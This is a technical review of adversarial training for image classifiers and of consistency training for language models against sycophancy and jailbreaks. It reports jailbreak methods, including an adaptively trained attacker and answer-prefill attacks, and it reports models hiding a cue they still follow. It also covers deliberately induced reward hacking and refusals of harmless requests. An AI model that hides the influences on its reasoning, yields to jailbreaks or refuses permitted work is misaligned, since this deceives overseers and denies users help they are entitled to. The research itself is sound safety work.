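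On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard as of April 2026, the top entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. It comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which trains a WRN-70-16 with the TRADES loss on 50 million generated images. The second entry adds an operator to the same network after training, the fourth uses Cui and colleagues' KL loss, and the fifth is a smaller version of the first. At least four of the top five therefore depend on KL divergence between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

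That does not make the loss the reason for their lead. Several entries differ mainly in one respect, which allows a rough comparison:

| Change | Clean accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| 1 million to 50 million generated images, WRN-28-10 | +10.2 | +6.7 |
| No extra images to extra images, Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 | +8.3 | +6.9 |
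| TRADES to Cui and colleagues' loss, WRN-28-10, 50 million generated images | +1.3 | +0.4 |

The second row also includes a better image generator and other recipe changes. Even so, data adds far more robustness than the objective does, and network size also adds more. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which shows a similar pattern. The top two entries both used 50 million synthetic images, and their robust accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point (71.07% and 70.69%).

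Pan and Yao caution that such scores may overstate robustness, because the boundary between training and test data can blur with enough generated images.

Better targets seem to help more when data are scarce. In Cui and colleagues' ablation without generated data, their loss was 1.6 points more robust than ordinary KL, but the table shows a lead of only 0.4 points with 50 million images. The networks differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Among CIFAR-100 entries without extra or generated images, their loss with AutoAugment has the highest robust accuracy, at 32.52%, with 65.93% clean accuracy. DAJAT, on the same architecture, is 0.7 points less robust (31.85%) but 2.8 points more accurate on clean images (68.75%).

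The third entry, MixedNUTS, changes the trade-off without a new training objective by combining the outputs of a robust WRN-70-16 and an accurate ResNet-152. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, 7.9 points above the first entry, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, 0.9 points below. No objective in the common-protocol table does as well, but running two large networks takes more compute at test time.

### Losses designed by AI agents

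*MLS-Bench* includes adversarial training among its 140 research tasks. An agent may rewrite the worst-case search and the outer loss, but not the network, data, optimiser or evaluation. It is given code for standard training, Madry-style training, TRADES, MART and TRADES with weight perturbation, and has 20 actions, at most three of them test runs, to improve on these methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

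GPT-5.4 wrote a soft-target method. It trains the prediction on the altered image towards a mixture of the one-hot label and the clean prediction, and it adds a penalty on small margins. Images with low confidence or a small margin get more weight. Qwen 3.6 Plus stayed closer to TRADES and MART. With p for the altered prediction and q for the clean one, its loss is

CE(label, q) + w · CE(label, p) + 6w · KL(q||p), with w = 1 − p_y

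MART's weight depends on the prediction for the clean image, whereas this weight depends on the prediction for the altered image, so it emphasises the images on which the attack works best. A comment in the code gives the arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order, so it is better to check the function call than to rely on the description.

Of the five agents' methods, Qwen's did worst on MNIST and best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experts who reviewed the code thought its weighting helped on harder problems but destabilised the easy one. They called GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive. They found that agents generally recombined parts of the baselines they had seen, and both of these losses do this.

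The agents scored lower than the best human methods across eight tasks on attacks, robust training and privacy. The human methods averaged 45.6, on a scale where the worst baseline on a metric gets 0 and the best gets 50. The averages for the agents' final submissions ranged from 26.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 39.4 for GPT-5.4. These averages do not separate adversarial training from the other tasks, and newer models have since replaced all five models tested.

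The task measures robustness with white-box attacks, so a loss that causes gradient masking could make a network seem more robust than it is. GPT-5.4's search includes a margin term, and Gowal and colleagues found that margin searches tend to produce networks that fail under stronger attacks. GPT-5.4's method would need a full AutoAttack run before anyone adopted it.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

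*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If η = 3/√d, the average of the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that relies on them can be almost perfectly accurate.

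An attacker who may move every feature by 2η can change the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. When η is small, the strong feature keeps its sign. The theorem states that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

The reason is that two situations look identical to the classifier. In one, the label is +1, the strong feature is correct, and the attacker has reversed the weak features. In the other, the label is −1, the input is clean, and the strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier must give the same answer in both, so whenever it is right in the first situation, it is wrong in the second. The first situation is p/(1 − p) times as common among attacked inputs as the second is among clean inputs.

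With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, so its clean accuracy is four points lower. No choice of target or loss can avoid this tradeoff.

Photographs may not behave like this model. In the model, the attack reverses nearly all of the evidence, since the weak features contribute about 18 to the log-odds on average and the strong feature only 2.9. The Bayes classifier should therefore change its answer. But people still recognize a cat when every pixel of its picture moves by 8/255. The leaderboard results cannot refute the theorem, but they show that current networks are far from any such limit, since more data still raises both accuracies.

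### SCORE and local invariance

Pang and colleagues (2022) blame the definition of robust error. Their paper, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argues that the usual definition demands too much smoothness. Let P(x) be the true distribution of labels for an image x, f(x) the model's prediction and D a measure of distance. The usual error and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), are

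usual error = E[ max over x′ of D(P(x), f(x′)) ]

SCORE = E[ max over x′ of D(P(x′), f(x′)) ]

Under the usual robust error, a model must make the same prediction everywhere within the perturbation limit, which is called local invariance. Under SCORE, its prediction must follow the true distribution as the image changes, which Pang and colleagues call local equivariance. A model that matches the true distribution everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so accuracy and robustness cannot conflict under SCORE's definition. In the alternating-strips example that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate TRADES, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 1 but a SCORE of 0.

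Nobody knows P(x′), so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. If D is a distance metric, however, the triangle inequality gives

D(P(x′), f(x′)) ≤ D(P(x′), P(x)) + D(P(x), f(x′))

By the triangle inequality, SCORE differs from the usual error by at most C, the average largest distance between P(x) and P(x′). Since C does not depend on the weights, reducing the usual error also reduces an upper bound on SCORE. Pang and colleagues replace KL divergence because it violates the triangle inequality. Their practical choice, squared Euclidean distance, also violates it, but (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² still gives a looser bound.

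The argument depends on the size of C. If the true distribution hardly changes within 8/255, the two errors are nearly equal and the definition can explain little of the trade-off. If it changes a lot, the bound is too loose to support strong conclusions about SCORE.

The results are mixed. On a ResNet-18, as described earlier, the squared distance raised clean accuracy by two points and robust accuracy by 0.3. RobustBench allows a comparison with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which also used one million generated images on CIFAR-100:

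| Network | *Fixing Data Augmentation*, clean / robust (%) | SCORE, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 62.41 / 32.06 | 63.66 / 31.08 |
| WRN-70-16 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 65.56 / 33.05 |

SCORE has higher clean accuracy and lower robustness in both rows, which looks like another point on the same accuracy-robustness curve. The recipes differ, so the loss may not be the only cause. A simpler explanation may be that replacing KL divergence with squared distance acts partly like lowering β, because the squared distance between two distributions never exceeds 2, while KL divergence has no upper limit.

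AdaAD's consistent lead over RSLAD may be better evidence for equivariance, because only AdaAD's target changes with the altered image. But AdaAD also searches for adversarial images differently, and it depends on a teacher that is already robust.

### Too little data or the wrong training method

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) attribute the problem to too few training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, they study two classes that form Gaussian clouds around opposite means. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs many more as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Wang, Ye and colleagues extend the model and prove that consistency training can close the gap with about √d unlabelled examples. Their proof assumes new, independent examples, but in practice they use augmented copies of the training images, which contain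 less new information.

On RobustBench, extra images raised the clean accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network from 60.86% to 69.15% and its robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. The gap between the two grew slightly, from 30.8 to 32.3 points. These results support the importance of data, but a shortage of data explains why both accuracies are low better than it explains the gap between them. Measuring how much of the loss in clean accuracy the extra images removed would require a non-robust network trained on the same images, which RobustBench does not include.

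Wang, Ye and colleagues themselves put more blame on the training method. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified images that an attack as small as 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbation of these boundary images during training, even to zero, changed clean accuracy but hardly affected the network's final robustness. Reducing the perturbation of the other images sharply lowered robustness. They conclude that attacking boundary images at full strength complicates the decision boundary for no benefit.

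The experiment is informative but lopsided because it compares a special subset with all the remaining images. A random subset of the same size would be a better control. The experiment also leaves misclassified images unperturbed throughout, although perturbing those images was important for robustness in the MART experiments.

Their remedy, Robust Alignment, asks the network's internal features to change in proportion to the input. If h is the output of any layer and Δ the full perturbation, then for every μ between 0 and 1

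h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x + Δ) − h(x))

Under this definition, when an image is changed halfway to its altered version, its features should also move halfway. Features that do not move at all also satisfy the equation, so the network may respond to a perturbation but does not have to. This requirement is weaker than invariance, and in that respect it resembles SCORE.

The common-protocol table gives this view modest support. Changing the training method, with the same network and no extra data, improved robustness in all six settings without lowering clean accuracy. The RobustBench results for HAT, which discourages unnecessarily wide margins, are stronger evidence. With a PreAct-ResNet-18 and one million generated images, HAT has 61.50% clean and 28.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.87% and 28.50% for *Fixing Data Augmentation*. If differences in recipe do not explain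 the 4.6-point gap in clean accuracy, small networks can avoid a good part of their clean accuracy loss.

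## Applying consistency targets to language models

A language model can answer a question correctly and then change its answer when the user adds "I think it's B". This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. A model may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone adds misleading framing to it, which is called a jailbreak. Consistency training can address both problems. The plain prompt replaces the clean image, the prompt with the added text replaces the altered image, and the target is the model's own behaviour on the plain prompt.

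### A worst-case search on word embeddings

An early method altered the vectors that represent words, called embeddings, instead of the words themselves. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used it to fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that time. With q for the clean prediction and p for the altered one, the loss is

label loss + λ · max over x′ of [ KL(q||p) + KL(p||q) ]

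Jiang and colleagues trace the second term to virtual adversarial training and TRADES. Their search starts from random noise, takes one gradient step scaled so that its largest entry is 0.001, and then clips every entry to within 0.00001 of its original value. The step's largest entry is a hundred times this limit, so most entries end at the limit and the search is close to a single signed step.

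SMART was designed mainly to prevent overfitting on small datasets. It raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a test of logical inference with 2,500 training examples, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a similar test with 393,000. SMART also penalises predictions that drift from those of a copy of the model averaged over earlier training steps. Without the worst-case term, accuracy was still 70.8% on RTE but only 84.8% on MNLI, so that term mattered more on the larger dataset.

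SMART also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% on a test set of questions collected to fool language models. Those questions are not attacks within SMART's embedding limit of 0.00001, which is far too small a change to turn one word into another. SMART makes predictions smoother, but it doesn't defend against any particular rewording.

### Training on answers to the plain prompt

Later methods change the text itself. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT):

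1. Sample a response y from the model for a plain prompt x.
2. Add a misleading cue to get an altered prompt x′.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the same response to x′, by minimising −log P(y | x′).

Although each training example has one fixed response, like a one-hot label, sampling the responses at temperature 1 makes the average loss equal to the cross-entropy between the model's original distribution of responses to the plain prompt x and its current distribution for the altered prompt x′. This is KL(plain||altered) plus a constant, so BCT uses the same divergence as TRADES, in the same order, but with a frozen target.

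BCT and TRADES differ in most other ways. BCT has no worst-case search and draws its altered prompts from a fixed set, so it is closer to consistency across image augmentations than to TRADES. A low training loss shows that the model ignores the cues in that set, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles the most damaging cue. BCT also has no counterpart to ε, because there is no agreed measure of distance between prompts. And it has no loss that trains the model to answer the plain prompt correctly, whereas TRADES trains on the true labels of clean images.

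Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, using only cues in which the user suggests an answer. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured that answer. For comparison, they trained a control model on its own responses to plain prompts.

| Cue | Before training (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
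| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the eight untrained cues by 16 points, while the control reduced it by 5. The benefit varied greatly between cues, and BCT did not help with the order of the options, where the prompt contains no added text to ignore. Training on the full set of cue wordings reduced the effect of untrained cues by 37%, compared with only 20% for a single wording.

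### Matching outputs or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that matches the model's internal state. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) through a series of layers. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

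average over layers and tokens of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is that vector after a given layer, and h₀ is its value in the original model, which stays fixed. The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares the vectors only at the tokens they share at the end. Training on all positions made the model diverge.

Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training by copying the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B at every layer and position while it processed the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with ACT raised the figure only to 64%, possibly because it cannot match the activations perfectly and covers fewer positions.

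The experiments used four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and included two baselines. One baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer its response to the plain prompt over its response to the altered prompt. The other fine-tunes the model on responses from an older model. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its percentage accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

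| Model | Untrained | Older responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
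| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the three larger Gemma models, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by about 10 to 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. The gains were much smaller on Gemini, which was already the least sycophantic. BCT gained 3.2 points there but lost 1.2 points on MMLU, while ACT's 0.7-point gain was within the margin of error.

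For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded on one test set and how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, attacks (%) | Gemma 3 27B, harmless (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmless (%) |
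|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 97.1 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Older responses | 6.1 | 69.9 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 76.2 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 56.3 | 100.0 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 11.0 | 89.4 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

BCT made Gemini far more resistant to attacks, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. With ACT, it refused few harmless requests but stopped far fewer attacks. As with clean and robust accuracy, one pair of figures for each method is not enough to determine which has the better trade-off. Irpan and colleagues also did not add training examples of harmless requests with proper answers, the usual remedy for unnecessary refusals.

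ACT and BCT change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the two prompts' activations, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Using both on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

### Why the target should come from the current model

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for generating new responses before each training run. Old responses may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, and training on a weaker model's responses may make the new model perform worse.

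The sycophancy results strongly support the second reason. The older responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and training on them lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiments, the older responses came from the previous generation of the same model family. Compared with BCT, training on these responses led Gemini to answer more harmless requests and Gemma 3 27B to answer fewer, and MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower in all three models tested. A much weaker model is not an acceptable source of responses, but a recent predecessor may be if the guidelines have not changed.

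### Scoring the model's own responses

BCT trains only on responses that the model gave to plain prompts. If the trained model starts to go along with a misleading cue anyway, it has had no practice in recovering. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model respond to the altered prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the plain prompt and scores each token y_t of that response:

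δ_t = log P_student(y_t | altered prompt) − log P_teacher(y_t | plain prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens before y_t. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, δ_t is ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79, and training makes the student less likely to produce that token. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, δ_t equals KL(altered||plain), whereas BCT uses the two distributions in the opposite order.

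In the earlier three-class example, this order gave almost no gradient when the altered prediction was confidently wrong. The same could happen here if the student nearly always complies with an attack, because it would rarely produce a refusal for the teacher to favour. For jailbreaks on the two Qwen models, Han and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt at temperature 1.5, which makes rare responses more likely.

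On-policy training reduced sycophancy more than BCT did in all three models. These figures use Chua and colleagues' measure:

| Model | Untrained (%) | BCT (%) | On-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The teacher can also receive extra helpful information. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact and trained the student to point out the hazard without seeing that fact. On-policy training beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third.

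### Attacks adapted to the trained model

A fixed set of altered prompts cannot show how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to it, and adaptive attacks have defeated several defences for image classifiers. Han and colleagues therefore trained a separate attacker, a language model with seven billion parameters, against each defended model. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning on 15 harmful requests and was tested on 83 others. It had up to 40 attempts at each request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table also gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

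| Model and training | Fixed attacks succeed (%) | Adapted attacks succeed (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 |
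| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 |

On Qwen3-4B, both methods stopped every fixed attack, but the adapted attacker succeeded on 17% of requests against the BCT model and on none against the on-policy model. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT's attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of robustness, because the model scores 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing would give about 25%, and so has largely stopped giving usable answers.

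On-policy training also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. The comparison with BCT is uneven as well. In the jailbreak experiments, BCT used one response per prompt, while the on-policy method used three to eight. BCT's learning rate was also ten times as high on the Qwen models and gpt-oss-20b. Some of the damage from BCT may come from these settings.

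The near-zero success rates need a further check because they may reflect the attacker's failure to learn. The attacker's reward is zero whenever the target refuses, so constant refusals give it nothing to learn from. Early attacks on defensive distillation failed for a similar reason, since their gradients were zero. Testing the on-policy models with a stronger attacker, or with attackers trained against the BCT models, would help to rule out this explanation.

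Such an attacker could also supply the missing worst-case search during training, but this would take considerable computation. Training each attacker took about five hours on one GPU, while a BCT run took about six minutes.

### Targets at other points in the transformer

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested two further internal targets in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Within each layer, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a small network called an MLP then processes the result. Attention consistency training penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights for the plain and altered prompts. These weights add up to 1, so they can be compared directly as probability distributions. MLP consistency training penalises the angle between the MLP's intermediate activations for the two prompts, measured by cosine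 distance. Both methods compare only the text that the prompts share, and train small additions to the attention parameters while the MLP stays fixed.

On multiple-choice sycophancy, attention matching left 1.9% of the original effect on held-out cues and MLP matching left 19%, averaged over five models. Both did substantially better than BCT. But none of the methods solved a second sycophancy benchmark, so these results may not extend far beyond multiple-choice questions with an added suggestion.

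Targets based on internal activations fail when the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text added after the prompt cannot change the prompt's activations, and the loss computed on them is zero whether or not the attack succeeds. A version of BCT that compares output distributions along the inserted text eliminated the effect of these attacks.

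Gautam and colleagues also used harmless biographical facts to get a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to adopt the identity of a harmful figure. This worked 93% of the time before training, 49% after attention matching, 39% after ACT, and never after BCT or MLP matching. But when the facts described harmless figures, MLP matching lowered the safety score of the model's answers from 90 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100.

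Gemma 3 27B was trained against one problem and tested on four to see whether the training also helps with other problems. "Frustration" scores distressed language from 0 to 10 after repeated rejection by the user. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to untrained | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Extra compliance when the attacker starts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
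| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, MLP matching | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training a model to stay calm under rejection raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%, presumably because the model learned to keep helping under pressure. In the third row, BCT on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce jailbreak success, although Irpan and colleagues had found a large reduction with the same model. Until someone explains that difference, this result is weak evidence that resistance to jailbreaks carries over to sycophancy.

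### Hiding a cue instead of ignoring it

BCT trains a model to copy the whole plain-prompt response, which never mentions a cue because the plain prompt has none. The model can therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that in two open models, BCT substantially reduced how often responses mentioned the cue on questions where it still changed the answer. This makes the remaining errors harder to notice for a person reading the model's reasoning.

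Their alternative matches only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Let r be the share of sampled responses that follow the cue on the altered prompt, and r₀ the share that give the same answer on the plain prompt. With T = 1 for a response that follows the cue and T = 0 otherwise, the reward is

−(r − r₀)(T − r)

If r is 0.40 and r₀ is 0.05, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and any other response gets +0.14. The reward does not depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

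On cues not used in training, this method reduced sycophancy as much as BCT in one model and more in the other. It did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of those cues, though one model mentioned the training cue less often. The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 responses.

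### When the behaviour on the plain prompt is wrong

Because these methods have no label term, they can train a model to repeat its wrong answers to the plain prompt. Gemma 2 2B answers 39% of ordinary MMLU questions incorrectly. If its plain answer is wrong and the user's suggestion is right, BCT trains it to reject the suggestion. Chua and colleagues choose the suggested answer at random, so this can happen in some of their training pairs. A test of sycophancy should therefore also measure how often the trained model rejects correct suggestions.

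Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied the problem with models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They then applied consistency training and measured the change in how often each fault appeared, over 20 runs per method and fault:

| Fault | ACT (points) | BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
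| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 ACT runs and seven of the BCT runs. The BCT result suggests harm but could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually gave non-sycophantic responses to plain prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic ones, which training then reinforced.

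They also propose that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, whereas sycophantic answers followed a fixed template. This proposal fits the table, but the quality of the plain responses could explain much of the pattern. A direct test would keep the fault the same and vary only the share of plain responses that show it.

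Irpan and colleagues' filter is a practical safeguard because it removes pairs in which the model already misbehaves on the plain prompt. Someone must judge those responses, however, so the method now needs some labels. Filtering also cannot supply a good target for prompts on which the model never behaves well. Those prompts need responses from people or a better model, much as MART relies on the true label when the clean prediction is wrong.
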